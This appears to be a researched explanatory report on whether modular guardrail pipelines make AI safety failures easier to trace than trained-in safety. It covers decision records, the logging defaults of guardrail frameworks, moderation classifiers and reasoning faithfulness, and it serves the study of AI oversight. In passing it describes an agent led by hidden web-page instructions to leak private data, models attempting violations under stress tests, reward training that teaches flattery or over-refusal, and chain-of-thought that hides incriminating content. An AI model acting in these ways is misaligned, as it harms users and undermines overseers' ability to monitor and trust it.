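# Do modular guardrail pipelines make AI safety failures easier to trace than end-to-end training?

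## The two designs and what tracing a failure involves

Companies that build products on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have two ways of preventing harmful output. They can build a guardrail pipeline by putting separate checks around the model, such as filters on what users send and on what the model writes. They can also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This trained-in behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A product that relies on this behaviour alone depends on end-to-end training, in which one trained system handles everything from the request to the reply.

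Under either design, a chatbot may give instructions it should have refused, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may delete files that nobody wanted deleted, and someone then has to work out why. Failures seem easier to trace in a modular pipeline because an engineer can remove a filter and test it alone, whereas it is hard to isolate one thing a model has learned in its weights. How far this advantage holds depends on what the parts record and how much each part's behaviour is affected by the others.

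### A request's route through a guardrail pipeline

Suppose a customer types a question about painkillers into a pharmacy chain's chat assistant. The question first goes through an input check, usually a moderation classifier, which is a model that labels a prompt or reply as allowed or not allowed, often with a category (such as self-harm) and a score. If the score is below a set limit, the software combines the question with the system prompt and sends both to the main model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines a system prompt as developer input that accompanies every use of an agent within the developer's own interface. The pharmacy's system prompt might limit answers to products the chain sells and require the model to refer all dosage questions to a pharmacist. The main model writes a reply and an output check scores it. Depending on the result,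 the product shows the reply, replaces it with a stock refusal or passes the case to a person. Some products send the request to another model instead. For example, Anthropic sends biology requests that trigger a classifier on Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology.

Input and output checks are the most common, but *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, also lists checks on retrieved documents, the course of a conversation and calls to outside tools. Checks on tool calls matter most for agents, which can move money or erase data by mistake.

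*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of a company that sells guardrails, describes the design in simple notation. A model M turns a prompt x into a reply y. The guardrail G is a separate function that takes y and returns what the user gets. With a risk score S(y) and a threshold τ, G(y) = y if S(y) ≤ τ, and otherwise G(y) is empty. A harmful reply can therefore get through because the score was too low or the threshold was too high. These faults need different repairs, and anyone with a log of both numbers can quickly tell them apart. Such a log entry is a decision record, which contains the input, policy version, score, verdict and action for one check on one request.

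### How training puts safety into the weights

A new model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests, write the reply they want for each, and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. This training lowers −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the developers' reply y given the request x. If the training examples pair thousands of dangerous requests with polite refusals, the model becomes more likely to refuse dangerous requests, including ones that weren't in the examples.

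In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, each reply receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The rewards often come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers human raters prefer. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point, so training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training, KL measures how far their output probabilities diverge, and β is the weight of the penalty. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) also describes a variant, Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own drafts against a fixed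 list of written principles, and the criticisms are then used in further training.

Training may therefore start from written rules, but no readable line in the trained weights corresponds to a rule, so developers have no line to edit when a rule turns out badly. Bad outcomes can also occur when no component is broken and the reward signal works as designed. Ezell and colleagues point out that users may rate answers highly for agreeing with them, which teaches the model to flatter, and that developers who reward refusals of malicious requests can end up with a model that refuses too much.

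### Most products combine the two

Few large products use only one of the two designs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of protection against cyber misuse, including trained refusals, safety classifiers around the model, and offline detection of abuse. If a monitor on this model flags an agent's action as possibly unauthorised, ChatGPT users may have to review the action before the task continues, while a task run through the API stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls training the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model and describes monitoring as additional protection.

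The checks are also trained. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional moderation classifier label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns the boundary from those labels. The policy text is not an input, so changing the policy requires retraining. Newer classifiers take the written policy as input at the time of use. A guardrail pipeline is therefore often several smaller models, each trained end to end, joined by ordinary code. The useful way to compare the two designs is by where the boundaries between trained models lie and what the system records at each one.

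An experiment on refusals shows why it is useful to keep a record at the boundary between components. In a guarded product, either the guard or the model can refuse a request, and published safety scores usually combine their refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately for one text classifier placed in front of two open-weight models, with 100 prompts in each condition. The classifier produced none of the refusals when the harmful content arrived in a form it could not process, and 41% to 45% when it received the same text as the model. Its share reached 99% only in a test setup that gave it a plainer version of each request than any deployed guard would receive. All three settings would have had the same description in a results table. The researchers could easily separate the refusals by counting exact matches, because a block replaces the model's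 reply with a fixed sentence. This is much harder for an outsider who does not know the sentence.

The company decides whether such a record exists and who can find it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators testing Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool got answers from Claude Opus 4.8 in some tasks, because a classifier had diverted the prompt. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had measured. Anthropic also hid one Fable 5 safeguard from users, but later decided to make it visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026).

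Trained-in designs can also produce records that help trace a failure. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) trains a model to commit to a safety plan before it answers, so an auditor can compare the plan with the answer. Many current models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes a reply. How useful either record is depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons reflect what actually produced the output. Faithfulness can decline from one model to the next. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

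### Four steps of tracing

Take a house where the kitchen lights have gone out.

- **Detection** means noticing that a failure has happened. Someone walks in and the room is dark.
- **Localisation** means finding which part, instruction or training step the failure came from. In the fuse box, the switch marked "kitchen" has flipped.
- **Causal confirmation** means showing that a change to the suspected cause changes the failure. With the kettle unplugged the switch stays up, and with the kettle back in it flips again.
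- **A repair shown to work** ends the job. A new kettle boils every morning for a week, with the oven running, and the lights stay on.

Decision records can help a great deal in locating a failure, but they point to a stage of the pipeline rather than the specific cause, and they are useful only once someone has noticed the failure. A check that blocks a request logs a verdict and a time, but the entry for a request it wrongly passes looks like thousands of entries for innocent ones, so the records show most clearly the failures that the pipeline prevented.

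Successful blocks can hide how often a model attempts violations. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates what a model attempts from what takes effect. Under one kind of stress test, Llama 3.1 attempted violations 82% of the time, but violations took effect only 41% of the time because outside enforcement stopped the rest. An operator who counted only the violations that took effect would have missed about half of the attempts. Logging attempts at the point of enforcement could have exposed all of them.

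For agents, this means that a record has to distinguish more than "safe" and "unsafe". *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each action as attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown. A forbidden file write that crashes halfway does not count as a success for the safeguards, and a model's closing message that it saved a file does not prove that the file exists. The software links each action request to its result by a shared identifier, cites a recorded event for every claim, and gives no diagnosis when necessary evidence is missing. It got the whole diagnosis right, including the evidence, in about 86% of 120 test cases. The method cannot recover events that happened outside the recorded boundary.

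Locating a failure is also harder when it has several causes. Ezell and colleagues give the case of an agent that sends private data to a stranger after opening a web page with hidden instructions. The page was malicious, and the code that cleans incoming text was too weak. They sort possible causes into those built into the system (training data, learning method, system prompt, and the scaffolding code that connects a model to its tools), those that come from the circumstances of use, and errors in how the agent handled the information it had. An investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools to choose among them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add the organisation's history, such as design changes made after launch and who approved them. This history matters because a classifier's score doesn't show,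 for example, that a manager relaxed the threshold.

Separate parts have their most obvious advantage in confirming what caused a failure. An investigator can remove or alter one check (an ablation) or rerun the recorded incident with a different check (a replay). Testing a suspected training cause in the same way may require training another copy of the model without the suspect data or reward. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, a single replay without the failure is only weak evidence of the cause.

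Engineers can repair a failure without tracing its cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, because engineers under time pressure often returned to an earlier version. A rollback ends the harm but may leave the cause unknown. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. Mitigation took an average of 1.12 time units, against 0.65 for other services (company policy allowed only normalised figures to be published). These numbers suggest that AI services are hard to diagnose, but they are weak evidence about the two safety designs. Most of the serious incidents were slowdowns and failed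 deployments, only 14.5% came from faulty model output, and nearly half of the services were still in development or preview.

### The case for separate parts, and the entanglement argument

The case for separate parts starts from ordinary software. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) use the example of a tax program with three components, one for income, one for deductions and one that prints the return. If the deductions are wrong, a programmer checks the income figure that went into them. If that figure is right, the fault is in the deductions component. Otherwise, it is upstream. Fixing one component never makes the correct ones less correct. A guardrail pipeline seems to offer the same advantage, since each check has an input and an output that a person can inspect, and often a text they can edit. Ramnauth and colleagues call this approach safety through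 "multiple, inspectable control points", but add that many of the checks are learned and prone to error.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes a related argument about independence. It proposes one layer that assesses risk and another that intervenes. The assessing layer uses explicit data such as planned paths and motor commands. It avoids the main model's internal representations unless the designers have exposed them, so a single error is less likely to corrupt both the robot's plan and the check on it. This also helps investigators, because they can examine a planned path afterwards.

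The tax program works because someone can state what each component should output, which nobody can fully do for a trained component. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google, is the classic account of the problems that follow. A trained model mixes its input signals, so a shift in one can alter the weight of all the rest, a principle the paper sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Models can also become entangled with each other. A team that has a model for one problem may train a small second model to correct its output for a slightly different problem, then a third to correct the second. Each now depends on the behavior of the one before it, and improving any single model can make the whole system worse. An output check that engineers have tuned to one model's typical mistakes is similar. When the company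 retrains the main model, its mistakes change, and the check's old threshold may fit them badly even though nobody has changed the check.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) shows the problem in a working system that captioned photographs. A detector listed the objects in the picture, a language model composed 500 candidate sentences from the list, and a ranker chose one. One caption described a blender sitting on a cake, though the photograph contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an odd sentence around the word, and the ranker had picked that sentence anyway. Although all the intermediate outputs were in plain English, it was still hard to tell which component was to blame. For another picture, correcting the detector's list by hand made the final caption worse.

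The researchers then paid people to correct one component's output at a time, fed the corrections back into the running system, and had others judge the new captions, using a set of 1,000 images. Corrections to the detector, the language model and the ranker improved results by 18%, 3% and 27% respectively, although the system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. Inspecting the readable outputs between components had not shown where the fault lay, but the experiment was possible because the researchers could insert corrected outputs at those points. Of the four steps, the separate components helped more with causal confirmation than with localisation.

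The entanglement argument is a weaker defence of end-to-end training than it may look. Sculley and colleagues describe entanglement first as signals mixing inside a single model, and end-to-end training puts everything in one model. They suggest isolating models as one possible remedy, but warn that this creates new dependencies. A typical guard is also less entangled than a caption ranker, because it returns only a yes or a no, and after a yes the request usually goes on unaltered. Entanglement should therefore cause the most problems in pipelines where parts rewrite text for one another, or where engineers have tuned one part to another's errors.

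### The evidence available

No published study seems to have randomly assigned the two designs to comparable products and measured how long investigators took to trace the same failures. *AUDITPLAN* prints figures for external guards next to its own, with the caution that these are not head-to-head comparisons because the underlying models, prompts and definitions of harm differ. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents in general as "nascent".

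The available evidence is uneven. Software documentation shows what a framework can log, which may be more than its users switch on. Companies' incident reports cover real failures with inside knowledge, but the company chooses what to publish. In controlled experiments, researchers know the cause of a failure because they planted it, but planted faults tend to be simpler than real ones. Court filings and outside investigations show how much outsiders can reconstruct without the company's help. Every added part also enlarges the attack surface, the set of points at which someone could interfere with the system. Security tests measure this drawback, which the other sources mostly leave out.

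## What open guardrail frameworks record: evidence from their documentation

A company can build a guardrail pipeline on a free framework, a library of code that runs checks around a model and can record the results. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can check every stage of a conversation. Guardrails AI, from a company of the same name, validates a model's output and can prompt the model to try again. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail lets developers call many safety models in the same way. The frameworks' documentation shows what operators could record, but not whether they record it or find the causes of failures any faster.

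### The form of the rules

An investigator has to find a rule before checking whether it covered a harmful reply. In NeMo Guardrails, the rule could be in several places. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* lists scripts in Colang (NVIDIA's language for describing conversations), Python functions, dedicated safety models, outside services, and self-checks, in which a language model judges a message against written instructions.

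Developers keep the instructions for model-based checks in a plain text file. A sample in NVIDIA's *Content Safety* gives Google's ShieldGemma classifier four principles, on hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment, and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No" and then explain. The library searches the answer for keywords and treats "yes" or "unsafe" as a violation. A developer who rewrites the question so that "yes" means the content is safe must also change the keyword logic. Otherwise, the pipeline can block content that the classifier correctly judged safe and allow content it correctly judged unsafe. A developer could find this error from a log of the classifier's raw answers, but not from a log of the final verdicts alone.

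NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* warns that in the first version of Colang, a self-check without a named policy inherits the policy of the check before it. Suppose a team wants one check for harmful content and a second for off-topic messages, but names a policy only for the first. The log could then show that a message passed both checks, although neither tested for off-topic content.

*Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) notes that a rule in Guardrails AI may be ordinary code or a machine-learning model. In one example from Guardrails AI's *Logs and History*, a model has to choose a weapon for a fantasy game and picks a spoon. The record contains the rejected value, the verdict, and a message that "spoon" is not among the four choices (crossbow, axe, sword and fork). With a rule this exact, the record alone is enough to explain the failure. Most safety rules, though, are closer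 to "do not encourage self-harm", which can't be written as a list of allowed words.

Any-guardrail can run gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's classifier that applies a written policy. According to Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer supplies the policy as plain text, and the library adds an instruction to end with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". An investigator can therefore change one sentence of the policy and rerun a failed case. The library also returns the classifier's full output, including its reasoning, which gives a reader more information than the verdict alone, provided the reasoning is faithful.

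### The order of the checks

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* lists, in order, five points where NeMo Guardrails can apply checks: when a message arrives, after a search for background documents, after the system identifies the user's intent, around any custom action, and after the model writes its reply. A developer can run several checks at the same point, either in sequence or in parallel. The first block ends the process, so the log shows which check stopped a message but not whether the others would have stopped it too. To find out whether the blocking check can be safely removed, an engineer has to rerun the message without it.

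Running checks at the same time can also make a failure hard to reproduce. If one check masks personal data while another reads the same message, the result may depend on which finishes first. NVIDIA advises developers to run such checks in sequence.

Many chatbots display an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. NeMo Guardrails has a setting that sends each piece to the user before the output check runs on it, which makes the product feel faster. With this setting on, a log can correctly record that a check blocked a reply even though the user has already read part of it. An investigator who sees a block in the log needs to know whether this setting was on before concluding that no harm reached the user. NVIDIA recommends turning it off wherever a policy requires checking output before users see it, but one of its own sample configurations has it on.

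Guardrails AI works in a loop. It calls the model, runs its validators on the output and, if one fails, takes the action the developer chose, such as correcting the text, asking the model again or returning nothing. It records each round separately, so an investigator can see which attempt introduced a problem. Any-guardrail's check with gpt-oss-safeguard takes one text and returns one result. The developer's code controls what runs before and after that check, and must also produce any record of the order.

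### What a default installation keeps

An operator who runs NeMo Guardrails with its default settings will have little to consult after a failure. NVIDIA's table of defaults lists both tracing (the step-by-step record of each request) and the capture of prompts and replies as switched off. The library emits log messages, but the application has to collect them, according to NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses*.

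With tracing on, NeMo Guardrails records each request as a tree, with an entry for every check and, beneath it, the model calls that check made. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* lists the fields, which include the check's name and type, whether it stopped the request, which model answered, and how many tokens (word fragments) that model used. There is no standard field for a score or a threshold. In a sample trace in NVIDIA's *Observability for NeMo Guardrails*, the entry for a message that passed records that the check did not stop the request, and its "decisions" field contains only the name of the action that ran.

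The recorded details also depend on which of two engines handles the request. LLMRails supports every kind of check. IORails is faster but handles only checks on input, output and tool use. If an operator has turned on content capture, IORails records a written reason for each block but not for a pass. The operator can still read the checking model's raw answer, which may be a single word. Scores are easier to get from LLMRails, which can return variables in which a check has stored a number, as NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference* explains. IORails raises an error if a developer asks for those variables.

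Guardrails AI keeps much more by default. For every call, it logs the messages, the model's raw output, each validator's result and the text after any corrections. This log is held in an object inside the running program, so an operator who may need it months later has to save it elsewhere. Any-guardrail returns a result that the application can store, but for two of its checks, gpt-oss-safeguard and *Nemotron Content Safety*, the result has no score because the model gives only a verdict. Without a score, nobody can tell a reply that narrowly passed from one that the classifier rated entirely harmless.

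Operators who mean to keep records can still lose them through small setup errors. Many send their logs to a central store through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such data. NVIDIA's *Exporting Guardrails Logs to OpenTelemetry* warns that if the first log message arrives before the developer has configured the destination, the software silently discards that message and every later one. *Guardrails AI*, a guide to the framework of that name from the monitoring company Arize, explains that traces of the checks go missing if the program loads the framework before it starts the monitoring tool. An operator might discover either gap only when looking for the log after an incident.

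Some operators deliberately leave the text of prompts out of their logs, because it can contain medical details, passwords or customers' names. GitLab's *LLM logging* forbids the company's developers from logging user inputs or complete prompts without explicit permission. A log may then show which check passed a harmful message but not the message itself, so an investigator can't replay it.

### Policy and model versions

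If a company edits its policy on Tuesday and then investigates a failure from Monday, the current text may mislead the investigator. A useful record has to identify the policy version in force when the failure occurred.

NeMo Guardrails' traces record the models' names but have no field for the policy version. NVIDIA tells operators not to assume that a decision comes with a "reason code, policy version, tenant ID, or replayable event schema", and to add version identifiers to their own records. It also advises them to version the library, configuration, prompts, custom code and outside models together, because changing any of these can alter a decision. A model's name may not identify the version that ran, since a provider can update a hosted model without renaming it.

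Guardrails AI's *History and Logs* lists no field for the version of a policy or a validator either. The framework stores the messages it sent to the main model, so any rules written into those messages are in the record. If a rule was written as code, the investigator has to find the right version of it. In any-guardrail, the developer supplies the policy as text, and the result does not include a version number.

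Most software teams could fill this gap easily, because they already keep dated copies of their code and configuration. They would only need to write the identifier of the copy in use into each decision record. Matching records to copies by date is less reliable, because a company may release a new policy to some of its servers hours before the others.

### When a check does not run

A check that depends on a model can time out or lose its connection. The pipeline then either blocks the message (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). This choice affects both safety and what an investigator sees later.

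When a check cannot run, NeMo Guardrails' response depends on the engine, the check and the outside provider, and NVIDIA advises operators to test timeouts and provider errors themselves. The IORails engine blocks the message and gives the user an internal-error message instead of the usual refusal. NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* explains that this keeps an application from reporting a technical fault as a policy refusal.

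Other faults are harder to recognise. Some checking models reason before giving a verdict, and the library limits their output to 1,024 tokens by default. If a model uses all of these tokens on reasoning, it returns an empty answer, which the software typically treats as unsafe. The software can therefore refuse a harmless question and record the explanation as a warning in the log.

Guardrails AI distinguishes four end states: pass, fail, error and not run. It also keeps the message from any exception that interrupted the process. Timeouts have no category of their own, so an investigator would have to recognise one from that message. Any-guardrail blocks the text if it can't find a verdict in gpt-oss-safeguard's answer, and marks the result as a parsing failure. The documentation page for that check gives no rule for timeouts.

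A framework from the software security company Mend takes the opposite approach. According to Mend's *Error Handling*, a request can by default continue after a check fails to run, and the results include a note of the failure. An operator who reads those notes can quickly find the cause of a harmful reply, but the reply may already have reached the user.

A "passed" result can also mislead, because on IORails it means only that no check blocked the message. If an application requests a check on a reply but accidentally supplies no reply, the engine skips the check and returns "passed". NVIDIA tells developers to confirm first that there is text to examine if they need proof that a check ran.

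### How the GOV.UK Chat team chose

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for questions about public services. Before its live pilot, testers trying to provoke bad answers found several problems that the team did not think better prompts could fix. The team decided to check each answer before showing it, and set out its options in a design record, *Output guardrails* (2024).

The first option was a separate model call for each rule. The team listed transparency and flexibility as its advantages, but it would be slower, cost more and use more of the team's limited allowance of calls. The second option was to put all the rules into one prompt and make a single call, which would be cheaper and faster but less transparent. The team also saw a risk that such a complex prompt would fail. The third option was to fine-tune a model, which might be more accurate but would require a large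 training set.

The team chose the single call, using GPT-4o, because they had a deadline and the single call had done well in accuracy tests. They also decided to show users one general message when an answer failed, rather than tell them which rule the answer had broken.

Both decisions made the product cheaper and simpler but made failures harder to trace. With separate calls, each rule would have produced its own verdict, and an engineer could have removed one without affecting the others. In a combined prompt, a new sentence about one rule may change how the model applies the rest. The team recognised part of this problem and listed the order and relative importance of the rules for later investigation. A user whose harmless question triggers the general message also can't tell the team which rule was at fault. Staff may have had more information, since a team can log the broken rule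 without displaying it. The record dates from July 2024, and the team may have changed the design since.

### A worked example

Here is an invented case. A customer of the pharmacy chain asks its chat assistant how to get her father to take a sleeping pill without his knowledge. The assistant suggests hiding it in his food, and the output check lets the reply through. The company has these two decision records:

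| Field | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 4817 | 4817 |
| Text checked | The customer's question | The assistant's reply |
| Policy version | 12 | 12 |
| Checking model | Guard model, version 3 | Guard model, version 3 |
| Score | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Verdict | Allowed | Allowed |
| Action | Sent to the main model | Shown to the customer |

The check prompts its model to classify whether the text breaks the policy. It then calculates the score with a formula that Han and colleagues use to detect false statements. It takes the ten most likely first words of the answer and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Here "Yes" had a probability of 0.39 and "No" had 0.56, so the score was 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.56) = 0.41.

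With only tracing switched on, NeMo Guardrails would have recorded the checks, the model and the fact that neither check stopped the request. The company itself had to arrange to record the text, policy version, score and threshold.

There are five possible explanations to distinguish: the reply never reached the check, no rule covered the case, the rule was ambiguous, the classifier made an error, or someone set the threshold badly.

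We know the output check ran because the log has a score for this text under this request number. If it had not run, the log would have an error or no entry. The investigator should still compare the recorded text with what the customer saw, in case another part of the pipeline altered the reply afterwards.

The company next reads version 12 of the policy. Suppose it forbids helping a customer "harm another person" and doesn't mention giving medicine in secret. The company asks five pharmacists to judge the reply under that wording, without telling them the score. If all five find no violation, the policy has a gap and the check applied it correctly. If they split three to two, the rule is ambiguous. If all five find a violation, the rule is clear enough, and the fault is in the classifier or the threshold. The log contains the text and version number needed for this test, but not the pharmacists'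 judgment.

If all five find a violation, a score of 0.41 against a threshold of 0.50 could mean either that the classifier scored the reply too low or that the threshold was set too high. The cause would be clearer if the score had been 0.03, which would suggest a classifier error, or if the threshold had been 0.95, which would suggest a bad setting. Replaying the case with a threshold of 0.40 would block the reply whichever was at fault, so it can't identify the cause.

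The company needs a larger sample, say 200 replies that break the policy and 2,000 that don't. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.50, the check misses 30 of the bad replies and blocks 20 of the good ones. If lowering the threshold to 0.40 would miss 10 bad replies and block 30 good ones, the company set the threshold too high. If it would block 600 good replies, the classifier is giving similar scores to good and bad text, and no threshold will work well.

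Engineers can also test whether a rule's wording affects a failure. NeMo Guardrails can run saved messages through input and output checks without calling the main model, so these tests take little compute. Suppose engineers add a rule against giving people medicine without their knowledge, and the score for the same reply rises from 0.41 to 0.88. This confirms that the wording affects the failure, but it doesn't prove that the old rule was ambiguous, because a more explicit rule can also help a weak classifier with a case that people already found clear.

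A check may also lack information it needs. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani (2026) tested written policies on replies to refugees and asylum seekers. Checks with access only to the text often approved claims they could not verify, such as a claim that an aid organisation existed. In such cases, the rule may be clear and the threshold reasonable, and the repair is to give the check a search tool.

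These tests all concern why the check passed the reply. They don't explain why the main model wrote it, even though the company had told the model in the system prompt to refer dosage questions to a pharmacist. Removing that instruction and running the question again would show whether it had any effect. If the model gives the same advice either way, the engineers have to look for the cause in the model's training, which the decision records don't cover.

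## What moderation classifiers reveal about their decisions: model reports and benchmarks

A decision record can show which check let a harmful reply through. In most products that check is a trained model, so the investigator still has to find out why the model made that decision. How much they can learn depends on the type of classifier, because some output only numbers while others generate written explanations.

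### Classifiers with fixed categories

The simplest moderation classifiers learn their policy entirely from examples. One of the newest is Iris Content Guard, a model from the AI company Reflection for reviewing logged conversations. According to *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, in a single pass. It is given no written policy, and its last layer outputs only 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. The software flags the text if any number reaches 0.5, though operators can set another threshold.

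An auditor can inspect the scores, the threshold and the policy that guided the labelling of the training data, but what the model learned from those labels is held in its weights. Reflection trained the model on 60,361 records labelled by a panel of language models and another 106,978 with target scores from a larger model. In a sample that people also labelled, the panel agreed with the human majority on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. A wrong verdict may therefore come from a wrong label or from the model learning badly from a correct one, and an auditor can't tell which from the score.

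The highest-scoring category is a useful clue to what the model reacted to. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests in its makers' test. It caught 75.3% when only the score for the correct category counted. The gap was wider for requests about illegal activities (76.4% against 66.4%), a category that overlaps with others such as fraud.

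### Classifiers that read a list of categories

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each receive a text prompt containing the forbidden categories and the conversation. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the categories it classifies as violated. ShieldGemma outputs "Yes" or "No". With either model, a developer can compute a score as in the pharmacy example.

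If someone saved the list of categories the model received for a decision, the auditor can read it, delete a category and run the case again. It is less clear how much the list affects the decision. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of guard models, classifies the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma families as not supporting user-defined categories. A developer can still edit the prompt, but the models learned from examples labelled under standard categories (13,997 for the first Llama Guard and 10,500 for ShieldGemma). If the pharmacy chain rewrites "dangerous content" to include giving medicine in secret, the model may still apply the definition it learned in training, so the saved prompt is better evidence of what the operator asked for than of what the model applied.

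### Classifiers that reason about a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in 120b and 20b sizes, applies a policy the developer supplies. It writes a chain of thought about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict, and the developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. An auditor can read the policy, the reasoning and the verdict, but can't see how the model combined the policy with what it learned about harm in training.

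In the main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its labels were right for all of them. The 120b model scored 46.3% and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from, so the extra training helped considerably. Both also slightly beat gpt-5-thinking, a larger model (43.2%), but not Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses internally (52.2%). OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each test contained, so accuracy on any single policy could be much higher.

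The same report says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. Ovalle and colleagues later found a large gap in F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct. On requests, Iris scored 88.8% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 74.7%. The test favoured Iris, which had been trained on the policy, while gpt-oss-safeguard was given it only at test time. Iris also averaged higher on four public sets of requests with their original labels, at 81.6% to 69.0%. An operator may therefore have to choose between a classifier that makes fewer mistakes and one that explains its decisions.

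Many large platforms will want both fast classifiers and reasoning models, because reasoning is slow and expensive. OpenAI first runs smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner assesses. If a fast classifier skips a harmful post, the pipeline produces no written reason for the miss.

Reasoning also makes the score less informative. A developer can compute a score from the probability of the verdict words, but Ovalle and colleagues found that the scores of reasoning models cluster near 0 or 1. This is probably because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes the verdict. The pharmacy's score of 0.41 against a threshold of 0.50 looked like a narrow miss. A reasoning classifier might have given 0.02 for the same reply, and the engineers would have learned very little from changing the threshold.

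The report's most important caution for auditors is that the chain of thought can contain "hallucinated content", including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. This can happen because OpenAI did not directly train the reasoning text to look a certain way, since it wants to see how the models reason. OpenAI gives no figure for how often it happens. An auditor can catch the most obvious cases by checking whether each rule mentioned in the reasoning exists in the policy.

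### Does the verdict depend on the policy?

If a classifier follows its written policy, deleting the rule that a text breaks should change the verdict to "safe". Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this on conversations that violated a supplied list of rules, removing only the violated rule. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% with its reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, which was built specifically to apply users' policies, did so in only 36%. In the remaining cases, it may have been relying on a general sense of what is harmful. Someone reading its log would still see a policy and a verdict, and would naturally assume that the policy led to the verdict.

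Rule order also affected verdicts. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules without changing their content, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. This suggests that the GOV.UK Chat team were right to worry about order. An engineer who moves a rule to a more logical place in the policy may change decisions about unrelated cases.

The opposite problem is a verdict that stays the same after someone tightens a rule. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard of the same name that checks agents' actions against an editable policy. In one test, an agent asked to keep analytics data for 90 days, which the policy allowed. The testers then cut the limit to 30 days, and the guard still classified the request as compliant.

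Li and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, but any operator who uses it could run the rule-deletion test on a failure of their own.

### Why a fluent reason may not be the actual one

Even a classifier that follows its policy may give a false account of how it reached a verdict. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses the standard distinction between faithful explanations and plausible ones, which only have to seem reasonable to a reader. Language models are very good at producing plausible text, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers also do not agree on a single test of faithfulness, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out.

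*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) explains how a guard could learn to justify verdicts it has already reached. Before the guard writes any reasoning, one verdict is already the most probable given the text. The guard then writes reasoning that fits this initial verdict, and finally gives the verdict that is most probable given both the text and the reasoning. Developers often train such guards on reasoning written to support a known correct verdict. This rewards agreement between the reasoning and the verdict, so the guard's reasoning rarely changes its initial verdict.

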